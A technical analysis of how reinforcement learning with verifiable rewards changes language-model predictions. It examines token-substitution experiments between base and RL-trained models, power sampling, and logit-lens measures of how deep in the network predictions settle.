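In the DAPO model, some confident predictions changed by more than 0.1 nats, even though the measure is biased against them. The word "only" is therefore too strong for this model in "RL Edits Only Fork Tokens", a chapter title in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs.

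### How much correlation with entropy the arithmetic produces

KL and the change in a token's log-probability, which measure how far a prediction shifts, both depend on entropy by definition. Suppose a comparison of two models found a correlation of 0.95 between a position's entropy and the size of its shift, with half of the total shift in 5% of the tokens. Before treating this as strong evidence that RLVR acts on uncertain tokens, we would need to know what figures would appear if training changed the logits without regard to entropy.

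A simplified text with two candidate tokens at each position gives an idea. At half of the positions, the model is split 99.9/0.1 between them, at 30% it is split 95/5, and at 20% it is split 60/40. This roughly matches the spread of entropies that *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found in Qwen3-8B. Now let training change the gap between the two logits by a small amount δ. If the likelier token has probability p, the variance formula for KL becomes

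KL ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · δ²

and the log-probability of the sampled token changes by about (1 − p)δ if it is the likelier one and by −pδ if it is the other. In the table, δ is either the same everywhere or drawn at each position from one normal distribution centred on zero.

| | Same change everywhere | Changes vary at random |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of entropy with KL | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of entropy with the size of the sampled token's log-probability change | 0.83 | 0.63 |
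| Share of total KL in the top 5% of positions | 19% | 56% |

The arithmetic alone can therefore produce a correlation with KL anywhere from 0.50 to 0.99, depending on how much the changes vary. Averaging the positions within bands of similar entropy first gives a correlation of 0.99 in both columns. Half the change also falls in 5% of tokens without any targeting, provided the changes vary. A correlation of 0.95 across individual tokens would be more informative if the logit changes were known to vary widely, because the arithmetic alone would then produce a much lower figure. Comparing the changes in the logits themselves is a better test, because they don't shrink automatically at confident positions.

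The same caution applies to a measurement in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They had Qwen3-4B-Base write answers to the 2024 and 2025 AIME, ran its RL-trained version over the same text, and marked the 10% of positions with the largest KL. They then used AUROC to test how well the base model's confidence picks out these positions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked position ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy alone scored 0.945 on the 2024 problems and 0.960 on the 2025 ones. A classifier that combined six features of the base model's predictions scored 0.969 and 0.980. Ranking positions by how far into the answer they came was barely better than guessing, at 0.55 to 0.57.

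Entropy scores 0.89 in the two-token example with random changes, so most of the classifier's success could follow from how KL works. One can still use the classifier to find high-KL positions without running the RL-trained model.

Zhang and colleagues also show how much the choice of label matters. On 1,324 other mathematics problems, they marked the 10% of tokens whose log-probability had fallen most (or risen least) after training. The best single feature scored only 0.63 at predicting this label, whereas entropy scored 0.95 at predicting the KL label on the same data. They explain that the log-probability of most tokens had risen, which makes the lowest 10% a noisy label. If fewer than a tenth of the tokens clearly lost probability, the lowest 10% also includes tokens that hardly changed, many of which will be confident.

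### Exchanging tokens between the models

To test whether the few positions with large shifts matter much for accuracy, Meng and colleagues had one model generate text and drew the next token from the other model wherever the divergence exceeded a cut-off. The first model then continued from the new text. For the Qwen2.5-32B models, they chose cut-offs between 0.03 and 0.1 nats.

The table's count of replaced tokens excludes cases where the second model picked the same token. The percentages in brackets are shares of the answer.

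| AIME | RL training | Main writer | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| | | RL-trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| | | RL-trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
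| | | RL-trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| | DAPO | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% | over 33% |
| | | RL-trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

The base model reached the RL-trained model's accuracy with 1.5% to 7.8% of its tokens replaced. In the other direction, replacing 5% to 10% of the RL-trained model's tokens lowered its accuracy to about the base model's level or below.

Some recovery is inevitable, because with a cut-off of zero the mixture would take every differing prediction from the RL-trained model and so be identical to it. Meng and colleagues prove a more general limit for a version of the rule that uses KL. The divergence of whole answers from those of the inserted model can't exceed the cut-off times the expected number of positions left unchanged. With a cut-off of 0.03 nats and 1,000 such positions, the limit is 30 nats, which still allows completely different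 answers, so it didn't guarantee that so few replacements would be enough.

The fall in accuracy in the other direction is harder to interpret. Meng and colleagues note that most of the base model's tokens were plausible in context, and that many were interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. But replacing 30 tokens in a long solution with plausible alternatives from any source might also lower accuracy. Replacing the same number with the RL-trained model's own second choices would show how much of the fall comes from the base model's preferences.

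Meng and colleagues also stopped replacing tokens after a fixed number and let the main writer finish alone. Accuracy changed gradually as they raised this number, and they conclude that the gain is spread over many decisions. However, they replaced tokens in text order, so raising the number also added replacements later in the text. The results therefore don't show whether accuracy changed because there were more replacements or because some came later.

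At positions with a divergence above 0.1 nats, the RL-trained models' top token was usually already likely under the base model. It was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL, and in around 30% of cases it was the base model's top token too. Only about 5% of the DAPO model's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, though Meng and colleagues think these rare cases may be important for reasoning.

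While training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, they also tried giving more weight to tokens whose predictions had just changed a lot, which raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving more weight to tokens whose predictions had changed little raised it to 44.9%, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the positions that shift most are the most useful to train on.

### Whether the token gained or lost probability

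Another paper from the same team at Alibaba, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), makes the case for the signed change in log-probability:

Δ(y) = log p_RL(y) − log p_base(y)

where y is the token in the text. On AIME 2024, the histograms of entropy and KL looked nearly the same for text from the base model and text from the RL-trained model, while Δ had a long negative tail for the first and a long positive tail for the second.

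Any two models that differ would produce these opposite tails, though, so they are not a finding about reasoning. At any position, the average of Δ over the tokens that the base model might sample is −KL(base ‖ RL-trained), which is never positive, while its average over the tokens that the RL-trained model might sample is KL(RL-trained ‖ base), which is never negative.

The replacement test in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* is better evidence. The researchers sampled each token from the base model, then used one of three rules to decide whether to replace it with a token sampled from the RL-trained model. The rules replaced a token if the position's entropy was above a cut-off, if its KL was above a cut-off, or if the token's Δ was below a cut-off. Across three pairs of models, all three rules reached the RL-trained model's accuracy with 5% to 30% of tokens replaced,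 whereas replacing random tokens raised accuracy much more slowly. The Δ rule needed the fewest replacements, around 10%, followed by KL and then entropy.

KL did better than entropy here, which suggests that a position's uncertainty doesn't fully determine whether RLVR made a useful change there. Δ may do better than KL simply because it avoids unnecessary replacements. Suppose the base model is split 60/40 between two tokens and the RL-trained model 5/95. The KL rule replaces the token every time, even though 40% of the time the base model has already sampled the token that the RL-trained model gives 95%. The Δ rule depends on which token was sampled, so it can skip those replacements and still produce almost the same text.

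Such redundant replacements are common. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, which used JS divergence as the rule, the second model picked the same token as the first in 30% to 49% of cases. Counting only the replacements that changed the text would show whether Δ finds more important positions or just avoids redundant replacements.

Like He and colleagues, the researchers point out that training pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, which they use to explain why the changes are sparse. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers sampled without the least likely tokens. Excluding only the tokens in the bottom 5% of probability at each position lowered the trained model's accuracy substantially, and stricter filters lowered it further. Unlikely tokens therefore affect what the model can learn, as well as being where predictions change.

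### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues used a rule that needs no cut-off. Their base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and they trained it with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, without supervised fine-tuning. They then generated answers as follows:

1. Both models read the text so far, and each names its most probable next token.
2. If the two tokens differ, the RL-trained model's token goes into the text.
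3. If they are the same, the base model samples the next token as usual, at a temperature of 0.6.

They tested this rule, which they call RL-replace, on the 120 problems of the AIME from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. RL-replace took about 4% of its tokens from the RL-trained model, or roughly 250 per answer. It raised accuracy from 10.00% for the base model to 18.44%, compared with 19.32% for the RL-trained model. The share of the gain that it recovered is

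(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5%

with a 95% confidence interval from 77.0% to 108.6%. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, the rule recovered 106.6% of the gain for this pair of models, 88.6% for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

The borrowed tokens also made the answers longer. The base model wrote 3,248 tokens on average, RL-replace 6,217 and the RL-trained model 6,504. The base model continues from text that includes the borrowed tokens, so the other 96% of tokens are not what it would have written alone.

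One problem was to count the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The equation splits into two cases with 51 and 67 solutions, and one solution belongs to both, so the answer is 117. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, while RL-replace succeeded in 10 and the RL-trained model in 15. In one successful RL-replace answer, after the sum 51 + 67 = 118, the base model's top prediction was to start a new section, but the RL-trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check for overlap between the two cases.

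This doesn't always work. In a problem about a rhombus, "Wait" led to a correct doubt about the direction of the diagonals, but the answer still relied on the wrong assumption. Both models and the mixture failed the problem on every attempt.

### The opening word

All 1,920 RL-replace answers began with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening. To test how much this word contributes, Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with it, then let the model write the rest on its own.

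| Condition | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| RL-replace | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

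One word recovered 35% of the gain. This figure is approximate because the base model's accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and adding the second word, "I", lowered the recovery to 17%.

Part of the effect may come from the prompt format. In 43% of the answers, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", a chat-format label that doesn't begin a solution. An opening word may help a model trained only to predict text start solving the problem, which is a different kind of improvement from better steps later on.

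The later replacements added another 5.2 points (95% interval from 3.1 to 7.6), or 56% of the gain. At these positions, RL-replace both stops sampling at random and uses the RL-trained model's choice. The fourth row of the table separates these two changes by using the base model's most probable token at the same kind of position. This gave 14.74%, which is 1.5 points above replacing the opening word alone and 3.7 points below RL-replace. Most of the benefit therefore came from the RL-trained model's choice of tokens.

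Zhang and colleagues looked at these choices in 38 successful answers to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, 74.7% were ordinary changes of wording, and 2.6% were opening words, pauses such as "Wait", or the prefix "Re", as in "Re-examining". But pauses were much more common than in the base model's answers, with "Wait" appearing 5.7 times per RL-replace answer and 0.3 times per base answer.

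Inserting such words by rule made the base model worse. Forcing "Wait" whenever the model began a new section straight after a formula lowered accuracy to 4.48%, and combining this rule with "Alright" lowered it to 0.26%. When another rule forced "Wait" wherever it was among the base model's top five candidates, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Together with the control in the table, these failures suggest that a pause helps only at a suitable point in the argument. The researchers didn't test the RL-trained model's "Wait" replacements on their own, so these results don't show how much the pauses contribute to RL-replace.

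### Making likely answers likelier is not enough

RLVR often lowers entropy, so it might do little more than make the base model's likely answers likelier. Power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in 2025, tests this without any training. It aims to produce each answer with a probability proportional to P⁴, where P is the answer's probability under the base model. Two answers at 60% and 40% would become 84% and 16%. Lowering the temperature similarly favors likely tokens one at a time, but power sampling favors likely whole answers, so it can select a less likely token that leads to a more probable continuation. In practice, it repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and accepts or rejects each new version according to its probability.

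Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. All methods had the same length limit. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | MATH-500, 4B | AIME 2024, 4B | AIME 2025, 4B | AIME 2024, 8B | AIME 2025, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 71.10 | 10.00 | 9.58 | 20.00 | 20.83 |
| Greedy decoding | 71.80 | 16.67 | 13.33 | 20.00 | 23.33 |
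| Power sampling | 73.45 | 9.58 | 13.75 | 16.67 | 20.42 |
| RL-trained model | 84.37 | 23.13 | 22.92 | 26.67 | 26.25 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% of the RL gain for the 4B model, and 19% and 27% for the other two models. On the AIME, it didn't consistently improve on ordinary sampling, and it didn't clearly beat greedy decoding in either year. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and greedy decoding produced a single answer to each, so differences of one or two problems mean little.

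Power sampling also made some answers worse. The share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Once a text starts repeating itself, a language model may assign high probability to further repetition, so a method that favours probable text can keep repeating. Applying power sampling only at the positions where the classifier predicted a large KL gave 9.84% on the 120 problems. The classifier could identify positions where RLVR was likely to have changed the prediction, but not what the base model should write there.

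These results count against the view that RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution over answers, at least on hard problems. However, the test covers only one setting of the power and one length limit. The sampler may also explain part of the failure, because it rewrites an answer a limited number of times and may not reach its intended distribution.

### With 256 attempts

RLVR usually raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt but makes its answers more alike. To see whether the two effects can be separated, Zhang and colleagues measured pass@k on the same 120 problems, using 512 answers per problem from the base and RL-trained models and 256 from RL-replace. All figures are percentages.

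| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 10.26 | 31.02 | 43.29 | 61.64 |
| | RL-trained | 19.77 | 39.41 | 51.85 | 61.40 |
| | RL-replace | 18.98 | 41.69 | 54.73 | 67.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 19.77 | 38.64 | 50.18 | 68.33 |
| | RL-trained | 28.32 | 50.10 | 57.35 | 66.82 |
| | RL-replace | 27.16 | 51.69 | 58.31 | 72.50 |

At 256 attempts, the 4B base model had caught up with its RL-trained version, while RL-replace, which mixes the two models within an answer, solved about seven more problems than either. Its lead is 6.1 points over the RL-trained model, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0, and 5.9 points over the base model, with an interval that just includes zero. Mixing whole answers did not produce the same gain. Using the RL-trained model for 92% of answers and the base model for the rest matched RL-replace's single-attempt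 accuracy but reached only 61.45% at 256 attempts.

As with Activation Replay, more varied answers can raise these scores by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. In 16 attempts, the base model gave 9.4 different final answers on average, RL-replace 8.8 and the RL-trained model 8.0. Checking the reasoning behind the extra correct answers would show how many are real solutions.

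The number of attempts also understates the cost of RL-replace, which has to run both models at every token.

### Outputs and the activations behind them

Inserting the RL-trained model's token choices at the small share of positions where it disagrees with the base model makes the base model's answers about as accurate as the RL-trained model's. Because token substitution is an intervention, this result supports a causal claim about outputs.

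This doesn't mean that the base model does most of the reasoning, because the borrowed tokens could convey the whole answer. Specifying a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10 bits, and 250 choices between two tokens could carry up to 250 bits. The borrowed tokens also include results of calculations. In the 38 successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, about five replacements per answer changed one number to another. In one geometry problem, the RL-trained model changed a length from 0 to 6.

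Substitution also doesn't show which activations produced the borrowed tokens. During RL-replace, the RL-trained model reads the whole text and computes its own activations at every position, including the 96% where it contributes no token. When it chooses "Wait" after the sum of 118, attention lets it use its activations at the numbers 51 and 67 and at the words that define the two cases. The two models may predict almost the same next tokens at those earlier positions, but the RL-trained model's activations there could still hold different information that it uses later. RLVR could therefore change activations throughout a text, including at confident positions, while visibly changing the output at only a few tokens.

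For the same reason, these experiments don't contradict Xing and colleagues' finding about image tokens. A more direct test would run the RL-trained model on the same text, copy in the base model's activations at the confident positions, and check whether the model still outputs "Wait". It would need two controls that Xing and colleagues' swap lacked: copying activations at an equal number of uncertain positions, and making random changes of the same size.

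## How deep in the network predictions settle, before and after RL

A language model forms its next-token prediction over many layers, but comparing two models' outputs shows only the final prediction. With the logit lens, researchers can read the prediction at each layer and see how early it becomes confident. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, report that predictions settle later in models trained with reinforcement learning, and that one base model's answers are correct more often when its predictions settle later. These findings would link RLVR's internal changes to better reasoning, but the evidence for the first is weak and the second effect is small.

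### Collapse depth

To measure how early a prediction settles, Meng, Xie and Chen read every fourth layer of a 28-layer model. A token's collapse depth is the first of these layers at which layer entropy is 0.25 nats or less, which for two candidate tokens means a split of about 93 to 7. If no layer qualifies, the token gets the depth of the whole network, 28. The score for an answer x is the average over its T tokens, divided by the number of layers L:

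D(x) = (1/T) · Σ d(t) / L

where d(t) is the collapse depth of token t. The table works this out for three invented tokens, with layer entropy in nats.

| Token | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | Collapse depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word ending | 7.9 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 16 |
| A digit in a sum | 9.1 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 24 |
| "so", where "thus" would also fit | 9.4 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.69 | 28 |

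The average depth is 22.7 layers, so D is 22.7/28, or 0.81.

The third token never settles, but it gets the same score as a token that becomes confident at layer 26. Collapse depth therefore partly measures output entropy, because every token that is still uncertain at the output gets the maximum depth. This would apply to at least a fifth of the tokens in the Qwen3-8B answers that *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* analysed. Layer entropy also sometimes rises again near the output, as Curth and colleagues found, so a token can count as settled at layer 16 but still be uncertain when the model writes it.

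### The contrast between base and post-trained models

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model's average layer entropy is below 2.5 nats (equivalent to about 12 equally likely tokens) by layer 10. In the post-trained version, it stays above 5 nats (about 150 tokens) until between layers 15 and 20. Meng, Xie and Chen found the same pattern in DeepSeek-Math-7B, with a smaller gap. They interpret the delay as a longer "deliberation phase" and suggest it is characteristic of strong reasoning.

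RLVR usually lowers output entropy, which should reduce the number of tokens that get the maximum depth. The overlap between collapse depth and output entropy therefore doesn't explain why collapse depth is higher in the post-trained models. But it isn't clear that reinforcement learning caused the difference. Meng, Xie and Chen call these models "RL-posttrained" without naming the checkpoints. They trained three 7B models with GRPO for a different comparison and may have used those here, but their plots also include a 72B model whose training they don't describe. If they used the developers' released instruction-tuned models, those had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and either could have caused the delay. *Sparse but Critical* found that supervised training changes predictions at far more positions than RLVR does, so the supervised stage could matter a lot.

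The choice of problems could also produce a gap. According to its caption, the full set of plots covers only problems that the post-trained model solved and the base model failed. Suppose two identical copies of a model each write their own answers, and we keep only the problems that the second copy solves and the first fails. If predictions settle slightly later in correct answers, as Meng, Xie and Chen find within one base model, the second copy will appear to settle later even though the copies are the same. This effect is probably too small to explain a delay of five to ten layers. Meng, Xie and Chen don't say whether the two models read the same text. If the models read different text, the gap also includes any difference in what they wrote.

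Another doubt is that the lens formula in the main text multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix without normalising it first, so entropy depends on the activation's length. With two tokens whose logits differ by 1, the entropy is 0.58 nats. Doubling the activation's length without changing its direction doubles the difference and lowers the entropy to 0.37 nats. A post-trained model could therefore seem less certain in its middle layers just because its activations there were shorter. Meng, Xie and Chen write in the appendices that their probe applies the model's final normalisation, which removes this problem. They presumably made the plots the same way, but don't say so.

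### Layer entropy in other model families

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training. They call the distribution read from an intermediate layer an "internal layer policy", because one could sample tokens from it as from the output. They measured its entropy while models answered problems from the MATH test set and averaged over all generated tokens.

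In every model, entropy was high in the early layers and close to zero at the top. It fell gradually in Qwen models, only within the last three layers in Llama models, and mostly in the middle layers in DeepSeek-Math-7B. Tan, Wang and colleagues also measured how each layer's feed-forward part changed entropy in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. These parts raised entropy in layers 1 to 6, left it roughly unchanged in layers 7 to 26, and lowered it in layers 27 to 36.

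These differences between families make collapse depth hard to compare across models. A prediction that settles at 90% of the network's depth would be late for DeepSeek-Math but ordinary for Llama.

Profiles were similar within a model family, both between Qwen3-4B and its base version and between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Tan, Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining don't substantially alter the profiles, and they attribute the profiles mainly to the architecture and initial pretraining.

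This is hard to reconcile with a delay of five to ten layers out of 28 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which both teams studied. But the teams compared it with different post-trained models, and the one Tan, Wang and colleagues used had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. They also left out the final normalisation because including it made the curves less stable and harder to interpret. Without it, some of the contrast between Qwen and Llama may come from how fast activations grow from layer to layer. Neither comparison isolates RLVR, so we can't say whether it delays settling in general.

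In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) measured entropy at each layer of recent reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. It stayed high through the intermediate layers and fell sharply in the last few. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the final layer typically gave its top token more than 90% of the probability, and its top two more than 99%. They attribute this concentration to reinforcement learning, which acts directly on the final layer's distribution. But they describe the late drop as consistent across language models, so the drop alone doesn't show that a model has been trained with RLVR.

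### The top layers of an audio model

In *Audio-DeepThinker*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used a logit lens and also compared activations directly. They used two stages of reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 48-layer model that answers questions about sound, music and speech. They rewarded correct answers, but they also had another language model grade how closely the reasoning resembled a reference solution, so this was not strictly RLVR. Accuracy on MMAR, a benchmark of reasoning about audio, rose from 70.1% to 74.0%.

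They ran the same input through the models from before and after each stage and measured the cosine distance between their activations (1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors). For the first stage, the distance grew from about 0.025 at layer 4 to 0.040 at layer 40 and 0.061 at layer 47, the last layer (numbering starts at 0). These distances are angles of about 13, 16 and 20 degrees. The second stage also changed activations most at layer 47, where the distance was 0.049, but it produced another, smaller rise around layers 20 to 24.

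He, Li and colleagues then applied the logit lens, with the final normalisation, to the trained model at the marker that opens the reasoning, the marker that closes it, and the answer. Entropy at all three fell steeply between layers 42 and 47, and was close to zero by layer 45 for the opening marker and by layer 47 for the other two. They infer that the model determines when to start reasoning at an earlier layer than it determines the answer. However, the prompt instructs the model to begin with the opening marker, so its entropy may fall earlier just because it is easy to predict.

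He, Li and colleagues also looked for the layer at which each of 34,998 generated tokens was decided. The average was 43.6, the median was 44, and the last layer was the most common. About 3,300 tokens had no "valid decision layer", a term they don't define. The largest changes in activations are in the same part of the network, and the researchers conclude that the new reasoning abilities are localised there.

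But they describe the lens results only for the trained model. The findings of Tan, Wang and colleagues suggest that entropy might also have fallen between layers 42 and 47 before training, in which case reinforcement learning didn't create the late drop. The location of the largest change isn't strong evidence either, because activations had already moved by 16 degrees at layer 40, and the top layers may be repeating or amplifying changes made lower down. Copying activations between the two models at different layers would show which changes the better answers depend on.

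### Correct answers settle slightly later

Collapse depth can help choose between a base model's answers only if it differs between that model's correct and incorrect answers. To test this, Meng, Xie and Chen sampled 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of the 500 problems in MATH500 and grouped the 8,000 answers by D. Accuracy rose steadily from 17% in the lowest group to 41% in the highest. On DeepMind500, a harder set of 500 problems, accuracy in the top group was about 2.6 times that in the bottom group.

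Collapse depth is a poor way to pick out correct answers, though, and most answers are wrong even in the top group. Its AUROC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing, and its rank correlation with correctness was about 0.15. These figures are consistent with the large difference between groups. If accuracy rose evenly from 17% to 41% across five equal groups, AUROC would be 0.62 and the rank correlation 0.18.

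The AUROC also compares answers to different problems, but a method that chooses between answers to one problem needs D to separate correct from incorrect answers to that problem. Meng, Xie and Chen also report a "pairwise ranking accuracy" barely above one half. AUROC already measures accuracy over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so this second figure presumably covers only pairs from the same problem. If it is below 0.6, as their wording suggests, part of the relationship between D and correctness comes from some problems having both higher D and more correct answers.

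Repetition is a plausible explanation for the positive correlation. When a base model gets stuck repeating itself, its next tokens are easy to predict and may settle early, and the answer is usually wrong. A few such answers would produce a positive correlation even if ordinary correct and incorrect solutions settled at the same depth. Removing repetitive answers and comparing answers of similar length would test this. Output entropy is unlikely to explain the result, because it would make incorrect answers appear to settle later. Tokens that stay uncertain push D up, and Yu and colleagues found higher entropy in incorrect answers, at least in RL-trained models.

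### Using depth to choose between answers

Meng, Xie and Chen built a sampling method on this weak signal. It extends power sampling, which did little for AIME accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and gives an answer a probability proportional to

p(x)⁴ · exp(5 · D(x))

where p(x) is the answer's probability under the base model. The method writes an answer in up to 16 blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it proposes ten rewrites, as power sampling does, but accepts or rejects them by this formula.

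The depth term has a small effect on any one choice. If two answers have D of 0.81 and 0.76, the term multiplies the first answer's weight relative to the second by exp(5 × 0.05), or 1.28. A difference of 0.06 nats in the log-probability of the whole answer has the same effect. Meng, Xie and Chen argue that this slight preference compounds over up to 160 proposals. But a sampler of this type approaches its target distribution as it runs, and in that distribution the factor is 1.28 regardless of the number of steps.

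A small preference can still raise accuracy a little. Suppose D is normally distributed across answers with a standard deviation of 0.05. The depth term then raises the average D by 5 × 0.05², or 0.0125, a quarter of a standard deviation. If the lowest and highest groups in the MATH500 test are the bottom and top fifths, this increase in D would raise accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

The table shows accuracy in percent on the two mathematics sets, HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). Power-SMC is another sampler that uses only likelihood. Meng, Xie and Chen trained the GRPO models themselves, on mathematics.

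| Model | Method | MATH500 | DeepMind500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Power sampling | 70.6 | 53.7 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | Power-SMC | 71.4 | 56.3 | 76.1 | 35.1 |
| | Power sampling with depth | 72.8 | 57.3 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 59.8 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | Power-SMC | 76.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 | 41.3 |
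| | Power sampling with depth | 76.7 | 61.9 | 61.8 | 42.6 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 63.2 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Power sampling | 42.4 | 30.7 | 47.0 | 34.5 |
| | Power-SMC | 46.7 | 32.9 | 49.8 | 38.6 |
| | Power sampling with depth | 47.5 | 33.6 | 50.8 | 39.2 |
| | GRPO | 49.2 | 35.2 | 52.4 | 33.3 |

Adding depth to power sampling raised all 12 scores, with a median gain of about 4 points. The combination still scored 1.2 to 2.5 points below GRPO on all six mathematics scores. It beat GRPO on GPQA with all three models and on HumanEval with both Qwen models, although power sampling without depth had already beaten GRPO in those two HumanEval cases.

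Power-SMC achieves most of these gains without any information about depth. The method with depth beats it by a median of only 0.9 points. The largest gain from adding depth is 14.7 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, where Power-SMC gains 13.9. Better sampling alone can therefore produce gains of this size. Depth may still help, since the two versions of power sampling differ only in the depth term.

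The scores are also uncertain by about 2 points on a set of 500 problems. Meng, Xie and Chen acknowledge this and claim only that the gains are all in the same direction. They also note that the 12 scores share models and problems. Some of the scores can't come from a single run, since 76.7% of 500 is 383.5. They may be averages of repeated runs, but the paper doesn't mention any.

Varying the probed layers gives another indication of how noisy the scores are. Leaving layers 4 and 8 out of the probe didn't change any of the three reported scores, so very few of the base model's tokens can have settled that early. A probe that reads only layers 1 to 4 should therefore give nearly every token the maximum depth. D would then be almost the same for every answer, and the method would reduce to ordinary power sampling. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.8% on MATH500 with this probe and 74.8% with ordinary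 power sampling. This 2-point drop is about as large as the 1.9-point gain from the full probe.

Using depth without likelihood worked poorly. Choosing the answer with the highest D from 16 sampled answers scored 63.2% on MATH500, while choosing the most probable answer scored 68.4%. A single answer sampled at a low temperature scored 69.0%. The appendices give conflicting temperatures for sampling the 16 answers, so it isn't clear whether choosing by depth beats choosing at random.

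### Training an early layer to predict the answer

If late settling helped a model reason, training it to settle earlier should make its reasoning worse. Tan, Wang and colleagues came close to testing this. For the first 30 steps of training Qwen3-4B, they applied the GRPO objective to the distribution read from layer 6 instead of the output distribution. This pushes layer 6 toward predicting the tokens of correct answers. They then switched to ordinary GRPO.

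The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.1 |
| Layer 6 for 30 steps, then GRPO | 58.5 |
| Layer 6 for 50 steps, then GRPO | 42.1 |
| Layer 6 for 70 steps, then GRPO | 9.9 |
| Layer 35 first, then GRPO | 58.3 |
| GRPO with a tenth of the learning rate above layer 6 | 58.1 |

Training only layer 6 made its activations more like those of the final layers and its readings more certain. A short period of this training improved the finished model, and the gain held up over three repeated runs. Predicting the output in early layers therefore doesn't necessarily harm reasoning, although too much of this training ruined the model.

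The improvement doesn't show that early settling helps, either. Starting with layer 35, the second to last, worked about as well, and so did training the upper layers more slowly. The choice of layer mattered more for Qwen3-8B, where starting with layer 6 gave 66.4% and starting with layer 35 gave 60.7%, below the 64.2% of ordinary GRPO. The most direct evidence would be where predictions settle in the finished models, which Tan, Wang and colleagues don't report.

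### Confident and uncertain tokens in a single average

None of these studies groups tokens by output entropy when measuring how deep predictions settle. Meng, Xie and Chen average collapse depth over a whole answer, and Tan, Wang and colleagues average layer entropy over all generated tokens. He, Li and colleagues separate tokens by their role in the answer. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues come closest, but they use the final layer's confidence to decide how to sample each token, not to compare how deep confident and uncertain tokens settle. When the top token's probability is high, their method samples from the output as usual. When it is lower, the method is more likely to mix in readings from earlier layers, restricted to the output's leading candidates. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.61 points for a single attempt and 1.03 points for 16 attempts.

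Without such a comparison, a later average can have different causes. Suppose that 80% of a base model's tokens are confident and settle at layer 16, while the other 20% remain uncertain and are counted as layer 28. The average is 18.4. If RLVR only delays the confident tokens to layer 19, the average rises to 20.8. It rises by the same amount if the share of uncertain tokens doubles to 40% and the confident tokens still settle at layer 16. Only the first case would be a change in how the network processes confident tokens.

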